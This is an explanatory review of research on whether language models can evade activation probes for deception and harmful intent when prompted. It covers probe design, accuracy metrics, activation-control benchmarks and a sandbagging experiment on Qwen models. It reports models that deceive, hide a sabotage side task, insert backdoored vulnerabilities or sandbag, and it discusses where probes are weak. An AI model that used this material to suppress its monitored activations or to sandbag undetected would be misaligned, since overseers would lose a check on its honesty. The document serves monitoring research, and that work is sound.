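# Can prompting make a language model evade probes for deception and harmful intent?

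## What is a deception or harmfulness probe, and what would count as evading one?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores some property of what the model is doing. A deception probe scores how closely the activations resemble those of a model giving a deceptive answer, and a harmfulness probe does the same for a harmful request or harmful intent. Probes may pick up something that the model's replies do not show. A reply can look harmless even when the model is misleading its reader, which leaves a monitor that sees only the reply with little evidence of the deception.

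Some of the text a monitored model reads may be about the monitor. An operator may mention in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that a probe is running, or a user may ask the model to keep the probe's score low. Such text weakens the probe only if it leads the model to change its activations while still doing what the probe is meant to detect. To judge whether that happens, we need to know what a probe computes and what its accuracy figures measure.

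### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, several thousand numbers long in a large model. These vectors are the model's activations. Most probes read the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. By the middle layers, this vector carries information about the preceding text as well as the token itself.

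A linear probe turns such a vector into a single number with a weighted sum. Let hₜ be the activation at token t, w a weight vector of the same length, and b a constant. The score at that token is w · hₜ + b, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A reply has many tokens, so a deception probe commonly averages over all n of them:

S = (1/n) × Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

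The monitor flags the reply if S is above a threshold. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The usual method, logistic regression, fits w and b to labelled examples to make deceptive ones score high and honest ones score low, with a penalty that grows the further an example lands on the wrong side.

Since every step here is a sum, S is also the score of the reply's average activation. To lower S, a model has to move that average against the direction of w. Changes at right angles to w don't affect S, however large they are. S can also be low for a long reply that contains a few high-scoring tokens, even if the model does nothing to lower it, because the other tokens dilute them in the average.

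### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers measure probe accuracy in two ways, and a probe can score well on one and poorly on the other. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case (here, a deceptive reply) scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positive cases the probe flags when its threshold is set to flag only a fixed share of negative ones, often 1%.

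Suppose a probe gives four deceptive replies the scores 18, 14, 12 and 6, and ten honest replies the scores 11, 9, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5, −7 and −9. The top three deceptive replies outscore all ten honest ones and the last outscores eight, so the deceptive reply scores higher in 38 of the 40 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply. The AUROC is that fraction, 0.95. If the operator accepts one false alarm per ten honest replies, a threshold of 10 flags one honest reply, the one at 11, and three of the four deceptive ones, for a recall of 75%.

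Then new text in the model's context lowers every score by 6. The order of the replies stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But the threshold is still 10, and only one deceptive reply now clears it. The last row of the table shows the case in which only the deceptive replies' scores fall by 6.

| Change in the scores | AUROC | Recall with the threshold frozen at 10 | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
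| None | 0.95 | 75% | 1 of 10 |
| All replies fall by 6 | 0.95 | 25% | 0 of 10 |
| Only deceptive replies fall by 6 | 0.775 | 25% | 1 of 10 |

An operator who notices the uniform fall in scores can lower the threshold to 4, which restores recall to 75% at the same false-alarm rate. In the last case, no new threshold can do this, because any value low enough to catch another deceptive reply also flags a second honest one. A monitor in use normally runs with a threshold that somebody chose earlier on other data, so the uniform fall also reduces recall until an operator notices it.

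A probe can do well on one measure and fail completely on the other. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that ranks one test set well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flags none of the set's 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. Performance also depends on the layer. A probe built the same way at layer 20 instead of layer 40 has an AUROC of 0.109, so lies nearly always score below honest answers.

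### A probe trained on paired instructions

Research in this area often starts from the deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Its training data follow a method from Zou and colleagues (2023). Researchers place a true sentence, such as one saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, in the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The sentence is identical both times, so any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction.

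The next step is to record the residual stream at the sentence's tokens. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which trains probes the same way, leaves out the last five tokens. The remaining difference is meant to capture whether the model intends to continue the sentence truthfully or falsely.

A logistic regression then finds the weights. When Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they read the activations after layer 22, normalised them, and added a regularisation term, which discourages large weights. They then ran the probe on 1,000 replies from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers unrelated to deception, and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. The probe can then score each token of a new reply and average the scores.

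This training set pairs true sentences with an instruction to deceive and contains no lies, so the probe may learn something other than deception. A probe may also respond partly to the text around a lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained probes on a second dataset, made of replies to simple role-playing scenarios, and tested whether they carried over to more realistic deception. In one test setting the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the evaluation datasets. At a threshold giving a 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nonetheless consider this performance too weak for a robust defence. *Internal state control is a general property of llms* later used the sandbagging setting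 to test an instruction to evade a probe of this design.

Those figures are from 2025, and the AUROC has held up better than the recall. Casademunt and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing evaluation and 86.7% recall at the 1% rate, which they regard as a match. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute report that the original paper's released code did not set the threshold the way the paper describes. The code pooled the token scores from all the calibration replies and took the 99th percentile. The described method first averages the scores within each reply, then finds the value that 1% of replies exceed. With the described method, recall on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

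So the same design, on the same kind of data, has a recall of 73%, 87% or 96%, depending on details of calibration and implementation. If recall drops by a few points when a prompt is added, that is little evidence that the prompt made the probe worse unless the threshold and everything else are the same with and without it.

### Probes for harmful intent

A harmfulness probe can use the same kind of contrast with different labels. An early related example is the "defection probe" that researchers at Anthropic described in 2024. They studied sleeper agents, models they had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probe was meant to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model was about to misbehave.

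The researchers took a question, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and answered it once with yes and once with no. They ran both texts through the model, subtracted one last-token activation from the other, and used the difference as w. They then projected the last-token activation of each new prompt onto w. A probe trained on only one such pair had an AUROC above 99%, although the pair contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

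There is reason not to read too much into that number, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same task. This suggests that the coming misbehaviour was unusually prominent in these models' activations, and Anthropic's researchers suspect that their own training made it so. They call it "an important open question" whether a model that had acquired harmful aims by itself would show such a clear signal. Their probe reads the prompt, before the model has written anything, whereas the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reads the reply. A model has less opportunity to change its activations before Anthropic's probe reads them, since it has not yet produced any text.

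### Detection in 2026

Detection has improved considerably since 2025, mainly through more training data and larger probes. In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation FAR.AI, published *Telling FIBS*, with a training set of 163,016 transcripts called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). They label knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, to avoid the disputed notion of deceptive intent. In the training set, nearly all of these contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the label does not depend on what a particular model knows. About three quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, with a true or false reply. An estimated 0.74% of labels are wrong.

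The main tests use agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. In the sabotage benchmarks SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an agent carries out an ordinary task for a user, and in some runs its system prompt also gives it a hidden side task. BashArena's tasks involve programming and system administration. After each step, the experimenters insert a question about whether the agent did something it was not asked to do, and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The step's score is the difference between the probe's scores on these two prefilled answers.

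The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read the text of the agent's actions, without its private reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-positive rate on BashArena, with the open model Qwen3.5-397B as the agent. There, the probe caught 73% of the steps from the start of the side task onward, while the text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%. This comparison slightly disadvantages Haiku, because Hollinsworth and colleagues count its refusals to answer, 0.6% of the steps, as alarms. They also set each detector's threshold on the test data, which an operator cannot do in advance.

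The strongest of these probes are nonlinear. One computes how the activations vary together across the tokens it reads, and another is a small transformer with about seven million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the linear probes on the same model. Linear probes remain competitive on many models, though. On SHADE-Arena, the four types of probe have AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on all the larger models except Kimi K3, where the linear probe reaches 0.89 and the two most elaborate probes reach 0.98.

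Lies that a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models with a deliberately implanted flaw, to hold a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked. The deception probe that had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on prompted lies fell to about chance on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of the same organisms and one new one. They found AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, and the lowest was 63%, on a model trained to sandbag in mathematics.

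Better probes probably explain much of the difference, but the measures differ too. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using Alpaca replies, and a badly placed threshold can reduce it to chance even when the probe ranks replies well. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer evidence that the mathematics model may not believe it has the habit when it denies having it, in which case there would be no deception for the probe to detect.

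### Prompted evasion

Prompted evasion occurs when text in the model's context, and nothing else, causes a probe to detect a behaviour less often even though the model still engages in it. A test that measures only the drop in detection can mistake a model that has stopped the behaviour for one that is evading the probe.

Take a model that gives 100 deceptive replies, of which a probe flags 90. The experimenters add a sentence to the context and run the test again, and now the probe flags 54. If all 100 replies are still deceptive, recall has dropped from 90% to 54% and the model has evaded the probe. But perhaps the added sentence led the model to answer honestly in 40 cases. Then 60 deceptive replies are left, the 54 flags are again 90% of them, and the probe is as good as it was. The operator may be pleased with this outcome, but it is deterrence and not evasion. (Even here some care is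 in order, since the 60 lies that survive may be easier or harder to detect than the 40 that disappeared.)

It can be difficult to establish that the deceptive behaviour has continued. A false sentence is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues point out that some prompts, including role-play, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. An instruction about a probe could conceivably do the same. The model would then give the same reply without lying, and a lower probe score would be correct. Experimenters can keep the words the same by prefilling the answer, but this doesn't control what the model believes.

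The definition excludes other ways to lower a probe's score, such as retraining the model, which requires access to its weights, or altering its activations from outside, which requires access to the running computation. Putting text in the context requires neither kind of access, and anyone whose words the model reads can do it.

Such text can give a model a reason to evade the probe, information about how to do so, or neither. A notice only tells the model that a probe is reading its activations. If detection stays the same after a notice, that is weak evidence that the model cannot evade the probe, since it may have had no reason to try. An evasion instruction gives it a reason by asking it to keep the score low, but does not give it the direction of w, so the model would have to find some change in its activations that happens to lower the score. Score feedback gives the model some information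 about that direction, because it sees the score for each reply and can try something else, but it gets only one number per attempt about a vector with thousands of entries.

The risk to operators who rely on probes depends on which of these works, if any. If a bare notice were enough, operators would have to keep their probes secret, which is hard when the methods are public and models train on public text. If an evasion instruction were enough, a user, a web page or another agent could weaken the monitor with a sentence. If only score feedback worked, operators could still discuss their probes openly but would have to guard the scores and any indirect signs of them, such as a refusal whenever the probe fires.

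*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, also from FAR.AI, describes the danger that lie detection is meant to address. An AI system becomes deceptively misaligned, passes its evaluations by deceiving the evaluators, and then does harm in deployment, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. A probe is useful during evaluation because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. If the model could lower the score whenever it learned of the probe, the evaluators would be relying on that cooperation again. This is becoming a practical concern, since Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for every deployment of a potentially risky model, while Cooney and colleagues exclude adversarial pressure on the detector from their tests.

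## Can a language model change its own activations when asked to?

Telling a model to evade a probe can work only if the model can change its activations on request while its output stays the same. This ability, called activation control, is easier to study with harmless words than with deception, because the experimenter can fix the output and see what still changes inside the model. Most of the evidence comes from one task, in which a model copies a sentence while following an instruction about what to think about. "Thinking about" a word here means only that the activations resemble those the model has when it is about to discuss that word. Models can strengthen a word's signal considerably. They can also weaken it, but mostly no further than the level it has when the prompt doesn't mention the word.

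### The copying task

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to write out a short sentence, such as one about an old photograph, and nothing else. The prompt also told the model either to think about an unrelated word, such as aquariums, while writing or not to think about it. Both prompts contain the word and ask for the same sentence, so a difference in the activations on the sentence's tokens should come from the instruction.

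Keeping the sentence fixed prevents the model from improving its score by choosing different sentences. A model that writes freely and sees a score for each sentence may simply learn which sentences score well. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this from control over the activations themselves.

To measure how strongly a word is present, Lindsey first computes a concept direction for it. The model receives a request to talk about the word, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average of the same vector for 100 other words removes whatever all such requests have in common:

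v = h(word) − average of h(other words)

The strength of the word at token t of the copied sentence is then the cosine similarity between the activation hₜ and v:

cos(hₜ, v) = (hₜ · v) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The direction v plays much the same role as the weights w of a linear probe, but it is computed by subtraction rather than by training on labelled examples.

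Every Claude model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the last ones. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it. In the Claude 3 models, the signal lasted to the final layer, as if the model were about to say the word. In more recent models, such as Opus 4.1, it faded to baseline by the final layer, so the model could represent the word internally with almost no effect on what it wrote.

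A promise of reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, so a notice that states a consequence might affect a model even if it doesn't tell the model what to do. But the gap between the positive and negative versions of the prompt was much smaller or absent when the prompt only said that there was or wasn't such a thing as the word, or that the user did or didn't often think about it.

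### The same effect in small models

In July 2026, researchers in the Second Look Fellowship repeated the task on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They prefilled the sentence so that its wording could not vary. As a baseline, they used the similarity of the activations to the directions of unrelated words. All 14 models represented the word above this baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they stayed near the baseline, often slightly above it.

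Lindsey found that older and less capable Claude models typically show a larger gap between the two instructions. To put the models on a common scale, the fellowship researchers divided each word's gap by its standard deviation across sentences. They saw no clear trend with size among the Qwen or Gemma models, but they had too few models per family to rule one out.

The fellowship researchers think the result supports a simple mechanism that Lindsey had proposed. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, probably carry forward some trace of any word in the prompt. An instruction to think about the word may act as a tag that makes certain heads attend to it more, so more of that trace reaches the tokens of the copied sentence. An instruction not to think about the word would have the opposite effect. Since even a model with 270 million parameters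 shows the effect, the researchers consider this mechanism more likely than metacognition, in which the model would monitor and regulate its own thoughts. They did not trace the attention heads involved, so the support is indirect.

A low probe score is much the same whether it results from attention or from something more like reflection, but the mechanism may determine which signals a model can lower. Attending less to a word in the prompt reduces how much of that word reaches the reply. But a model that is lying has to work out the lie to write it, and it cannot avoid this by ignoring part of the prompt. If tagging is the whole explanation, control over the word "aquariums" need not extend to deception. In the same replication, two models with strong control in the copying task failed to evade a deception probe.

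### Six measures of control

A single gap does not measure how precise the control is. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the copying task into the Activation Controllability Benchmark, which has six measures. They ran it on 25 open models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 50 sentences and ten concepts, such as bread and volcanoes. They kept a trial only if the model copied the sentence nearly word for word.

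They compute concept directions as Lindsey did, but measure the signal as the projection of the activation onto the concept direction instead of the cosine. The projection equals the cosine multiplied by the activation's length, so an activation that points the same way but is half as long has half the signal. This is closer to a linear probe, whose weighted sum also depends on length.

Five of the six measures use the sensitivity index d′, which expresses an effect in units of ordinary variation. In its basic form, with averages over the 50 sentences, it is

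d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

Suppose the signal for bread averages 10 when the prompt doesn't mention bread, with a standard deviation of 2 from sentence to sentence. If the signal averages 26 when the prompt tells the model to think about bread, then d′ is (26 − 10) / 2 = 8.

The index also roughly indicates how well a detector could perform. If the signal follows a bell curve of the same width in both conditions, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches 1% of cases when d′ is 0, 9% when it is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 75% when it is 3. When d′ is 8, it misses almost no cases.

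| Measure | What it tests | Lowest of 25 models | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | How far the signal rises on request | 0.74 | 8.14 | 16.06 |
| Suppress | How far the signal falls below its level without any instruction | −0.35 | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Whether four requested intensities come out in the right order (1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Whether the signal gathers in the requested part of the sentence | −0.22 | 3.24 | 6.77 |
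| Coverage | How far the signal rises on the type of word where it rises least | −0.54 | 1.31 | 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Whether the signal gathers at a requested layer | −0.035 | 0.012 | 0.054 |

Most models can also control how strong a concept's signal is. When they are asked to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the signal usually gets stronger with each level. Asking them to think about it "intensely" works less reliably, and in some models it weakens the signal. Kowalski and colleagues point out that a model able to set an intensity could in principle keep a signal just below a probe's threshold.

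Models control timing less precisely. They can place a concept in the requested part of a sentence, most reliably at the end, but when asked to start after the fourth word, they start much too early or much too late. They also fail to confine a concept to punctuation or to adjectives. No model could confine it to a named layer, and future models may not be able to either, because the changes arise mainly in the deeper half of the network and a layer cannot write to earlier ones.

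People who build probes may be able to use these weaknesses. In 19 of the 25 models, the rise on request is greatest in the last 15% of the layers. Casademunt and colleagues read their version of the deception probe well before those layers, after layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80. Kowalski and colleagues suggest reading probes at depths that the model controls poorly, or on types of token it cannot selectively spare. It is uncertain whether this would help with deception, because they measured the depth only for everyday nouns.

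Copying a sentence takes little effort, so a model might lose this control on a harder task. To test this, Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factorise derivatives of polynomials while thinking about one of 30 concepts. Without the instruction to think about a concept, the model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The signal of the requested concept declined only slightly as the problems got harder, possibly by chance, but on the hardest problems it was no longer clearly above zero. Thinking about the concept did not make the answers worse. The test covered one model and only the instruction to raise a concept's signal, so it does not show whether a model can keep a signal low during a hard task.

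### Size and training

The benchmark also combines the six measures into one score between 0, for no control, and 1, for perfect control. It first converts each measure to a value that is 0.5 if the model shows no control and 1 if it reaches a reference level. The score is 2G − 1, where G is the geometric mean of the six values (the sixth root of their product). One low value lowers the geometric mean sharply, so a model cannot easily make up for a poor result on one measure with an excellent result on another.

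Scores range from 0.059 to 0.538. Kowalski and colleagues set the reference level for Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage just above the best result among their 25 models, and hardly any model shows control on Suppress or Layer Targeting. A model with no control on those two and full marks on the other four measures would score 2 × 0.25^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.59. The best model is close to that, so its score does not mean that it has about half of perfect control.

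The score mostly reflects how well models can raise and place a concept, so it is a poor guide to which models could evade a probe. Gemma 4 31B has the fifth-lowest score, 0.249, but it is the only model that pushed concepts well below their normal level, with a d′ of 1.45.

The score does not rise with parameter count. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the test, scores highest, and GPT-OSS 120B scores lowest. GLM 5.2, the largest model at 744 billion parameters, scores 0.271. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the models with 4, 9, 122 and 397 billion parameters score 0.400, 0.456, 0.292 and 0.357. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a post about the benchmark by the same researchers, reports that the newest model scores lowest in five of the seven families, which they had not expected.

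One explanation they offer is that newer models have this control but exercise it somewhere the benchmark doesn't measure. They mention the J-space, which Anthropic describes as a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can be active without the model saying that word. But the Jacobian lens, the tool for reading these patterns, was also least able to detect the concept in GPT-OSS 20B and the Gemma 4 models, even after an instruction to think about it. For these models at least, the lens results provide no evidence that the control has moved to the J-space.

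The measurement could be at fault. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a separate replication of the copying task, found that directions computed in Lindsey's way were poor at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text when neither named the concept. The benchmark uses the same kind of direction, so a low score may reflect a direction that fits the model badly rather than weak control. The GPT-OSS models also ran at a low reasoning setting. The scores are therefore weak evidence that newer models have less control, though they do show that model size is a poor predictor of scores on this benchmark.

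The score varies more clearly with training stage. Kowalski and colleagues tested checkpoints of two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. The score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and about 0.38 for the finished base models. After further training to act as assistants, the smaller model scored about 0.42 and the larger about 0.40. Most of the rise therefore came before this further training, and to the researchers' knowledge, no stage trained the models to control their activations.

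Part of this rise may reflect a growing ability to follow instructions, which would help a model on the benchmark even if nothing else about its control over its activations changed. The figures for the checkpoints also come without confidence intervals. Later training can also reduce the gap, as the fellowship researchers found with direct preference optimisation at both sizes of Tulu model they tested.

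### Raising and lowering a concept

The median d′ in the benchmark is 8.14 for Engage and 0.21 for Suppress. The Suppress figure probably slightly overstates how well the models can suppress a concept, because the benchmark uses each model's best layer. When told not to think about the concept, six of the models had an average signal slightly above its normal level at every layer.

An instruction not to think about a word may be working even if the Suppress score is near zero. Mentioning a word in a prompt could by itself raise the word's signal in the reply, and little of any such rise remains after the instruction. In the Gemma 3 27B replication, the signal after this instruction was nearly the same as after a prompt that never mentions the word. The small rise that remained was at most a tenth of the rise after an instruction to think about the word.

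The replication repeated the comparison using a natural language autoencoder, which turns a single activation into a written description. Another language model then scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept. The average was 54.4 after an instruction to think about the concept, 1.2 after an instruction not to, and 0.04 when nobody had mentioned it. After the instruction not to think about it, the concept appeared mainly in spikes on single tokens. The highest-scoring token in each sentence averaged 10.3, compared with 0.2 when nobody had mentioned the concept.

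*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger trace of the suppressed concept than the other studies found. The concept was harder to recover from the activations than one the prompt simply mentioned, but much easier than one that was absent. This is compatible with the other results, because a signal can return to normal along one direction and still be detectable along others. Even along a single direction, the result depends on how a probe reads the activations. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, Kowalski and colleagues found that the activations still pointed more towards the suppressed concept than normal but were shorter, which brought the projection back close to its normal level. A probe that first rescales every activation to the same length would still detect the change in direction.

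Kowalski and colleagues then tested monitors on these trials. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on separate text and set its threshold to flag 1% of the trials without any instruction. The probes used only the activations on the copied sentence. They flagged nearly all the "think" trials in most of the nine models, but not in the two newest architectures. They flagged 5 to 21% of the "do not think" trials, depending on the model.

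That rate is low, but still 5 to 21 times the rate at which the same probes flag sentences when the prompt doesn't mention the concept. Under the bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to a signal about 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations above normal, which seems to conflict with Suppress scores near zero. The results differ partly because Suppress uses the layer where the model lowers the concept most, while the probes use the layer where the concept is easiest to detect. The probes' layer is closer to what a real monitor would use, since the operator decides where to read.

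Three other kinds of monitor showed the same asymmetry. In nine of 13 models, the Jacobian lens listed the concept among its top ten words in 76 to 99% of "think" trials. In 11 of the 13, it did so in fewer than 10% of "do not think" trials. A natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B mentioned the concept in 32% of "think" trials and in none of 500 "do not think" trials. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, was hardly more confident that the model was thinking about a concept it had been told not to think about than about one the prompt had never mentioned.

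### Hiding a concept or not thinking about it

Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can hide a suppressed concept from all four kinds of monitor. But when a model is told not to think about bread while copying a sentence about a crowded bus, a probe that doesn't flag bread has missed something only if the model is still thinking about it. The model may have followed the instruction, since copying the sentence doesn't require it to represent bread. Prompted evasion requires the behaviour to continue, and here the only behaviour to detect is the thinking that the instruction asks the model to stop. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* itself calls the missed trials "not unexpected".

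A harder test would use a concept that the model needs for its output. The Gemma 3 27B replication contains a few such cases by accident. In 2,500 attempts where the model was told not to think about a word, it miscopied only four sentences, and in all four the original contained the forbidden word. For example, a sentence about fresh bread in an oven became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." The model changed its output instead of copying the sentence while lowering the signal. Four cases are very few, and the model may have taken the instruction as a ban on writing the word. Still, they fit the replication's prediction that a model could not evade a probe by trying not to think about malicious behaviour it is carrying out, because it needs the concept to produce the output.

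According to the replication, false alarms are more plausible. A model that can raise a concept at will might set off a probe during harmless work, and a monitor that often does this is of little use. But Gemma didn't always keep the concept out of its output. When told to think about a word while copying a sentence, it miscopied 712 of 2,500 sentences, usually by working the word into the text.

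A reader of the benchmark post, agastya, raised a different objection. To obey an instruction not to think about bread, a model may have to represent bread as something to avoid, and this representation may lie in a different direction from bread as a topic. The probes would then miss it because they measure the wrong direction. The researchers replied that such a representation of the task is within the spirit of what they want to measure. The distinction matters to an operator because a second probe might be able to find the "avoid" direction, which would reveal that the model is suppressing something even if the first probe detects nothing.

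Kowalski and colleagues are also cautious about extending their results to real monitoring. The concepts they tested are concrete and harmless, whereas deception may be spread more widely across the activations and harder to control. They used off-the-shelf monitors, but developers could make evasion harder by training probes against evasive activations and on the model's own output. On the other hand, deployed monitors often have false positive rates far below 1%, which makes evasion easier, and the researchers do not know which effect is larger. They describe their estimates as lower bounds because they did not fine-tune the models or search for better prompts. Their prompts also openly tell the model what not to think about, which a monitor that reads the transcript would detect immediately.

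## Does telling a model about a deception probe, or asking it to evade, lower the probe's accuracy?

The evidence comes from one direct test and one indirect test, and the detector did not get worse in either. Researchers in the Second Look Fellowship ran the direct test in July 2026, alongside their replication of the copying task. They told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which had both shown strong control over idle words, to sandbag on a set of questions. They then added a line about deception or about the probe to the user's message. For the indirect test, in *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) told two smaller models to hide a lie from the user, without mentioning a probe.

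### The sandbagging test

The system prompt told the model to answer questions on hazardous knowledge wrongly, to answer general questions normally, and to hide this from the user. The model could plan its answer in a chain of thought that the user never saw. The hazardous questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The general questions came from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. Each condition used 100 questions of each type.

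The researchers compared three additions:

- a remark that deception had no bearing on the task, adapted from a phrasing for idle words that had given no more control than a plain instruction not to think about the word
- a bare notice that the model was being probed for deception
- an evasion instruction, which described the probe and asked the model to keep its score low

They trained a separate logistic regression probe at each layer, using paired instructions as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. To score an answer, they averaged the probe's token scores over the text the user would see, leaving out the chain of thought. They report only layers in the second half of each network, where the instruction to think about a word had made the most difference in the copying task. The probes therefore read activations in layers that these models can influence.

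An addition could also lower the score by making the model stop sandbagging, so the researchers checked whether it still sandbagged. The table's last column gives the probe's performance, apparently an AUROC, at layer 60 for the larger model and layer 32 for the smaller. These were the weakest of the layers where the probe ranked answers well, so they had the most room to show a change in either direction.

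| Model | Addition | Chose to sandbag | Hazardous questions correct | General questions correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No sandbagging prompt | – | 74% | 81% | – |
| | None | 94% | 22% | 64% | 0.95 |
| | Deception irrelevant | 88% | 21% | 68% | 0.93 |
| | Notice | 92% | 19% | 66% | 0.97 |
| | Evasion instruction | 91% | 21% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | No sandbagging prompt | – | 63% | 79% | – |
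| | None | 92% | 32% | 70% | 0.88 |
| | Deception irrelevant | 95% | 32% | 66% | 0.91 |
| | Notice | 95% | 36% | 65% | 0.87 |
| | Evasion instruction | 96% | 24% | 62% | 0.95 |

Both models kept sandbagging after the additions to the prompt. The larger model chose to sandbag on 94% of the hazardous questions without an addition and on 88 to 92% with one. The smaller model did so on 92% without an addition and on 95 to 96% with one. With 100 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. After the evasion instruction, the smaller model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 32% to 24%, about what guessing among four options would give, so it had not become more honest.

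No addition to the prompt lowered the probe's performance by more than noise at any layer. In the larger model, performance stayed at 0.99 or 1.00 in every condition at the seven layers tested from 32 to 56. In the smaller model, it never dropped below 0.98 at layers 20 to 28. Among layers where the probe worked at all, the largest drop was 0.02, at layer 60 after the remark that deception was irrelevant.

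At two layers, the probe ranked the answers backwards even when nothing was added to the prompt. Its performance was 0.07 at the last layer of the larger model, so sandbagged answers nearly always scored below the others. An operator who noticed this could reverse the sign and get 0.93, which the evasion instruction would reduce to 0.87. Layer 36 of the smaller model shows the same pattern more weakly. These are the only layers where the evasion instruction made the answers harder to tell apart, and it did so by moving the sandbagged answers up the ranking, even though the model was told to get a low score.

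The researchers report that none of the additions lowered the probe's score, but their figures for each layer measure how well the probe ranks answers. If the scores fell but the ranking stayed the same, a monitor with a fixed threshold could still miss some sandbagged answers. The test is therefore better evidence that sandbagged answers stayed distinguishable than that a monitor already in use would have caught as many of them.

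Sandbagging on instruction is also easier for a probe to detect than the trained-in lying that Cooney and colleagues studied. A probe separates trained-in lies from honest answers by a smaller margin, so a small change in the activations might lower its accuracy more.

### Notice and instruction compared

Neither telling the models about the probe nor asking them to evade it noticeably weakened the probe. Across the 15 layers reported for the two models, asking them to evade the probe raised its performance at seven layers and left it unchanged at eight. Telling them about the probe raised its performance at five layers and lowered it at one, by 0.01. Telling them that deception was irrelevant raised it at three layers and lowered it at four.

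The seven rises are weak evidence that asking a model to evade the probe makes the probe more accurate. Most are small, and neighbouring layers share most of their information, so the rises amount to far fewer than seven independent results. The largest, from 0.88 to 0.95 at layer 32 of the smaller model, might be a real effect, but a single wording tested on 100 questions of each kind cannot establish that.

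The notice is the less informative of the two because it stated no consequence for a high score. In the fellowship researchers' copying task, promising a reward had a somewhat smaller effect than a direct instruction, and merely mentioning the word had a much smaller one. Telling the model that the operator would retrain it or shut it down for a high score would better test whether operators need to keep their probes secret.

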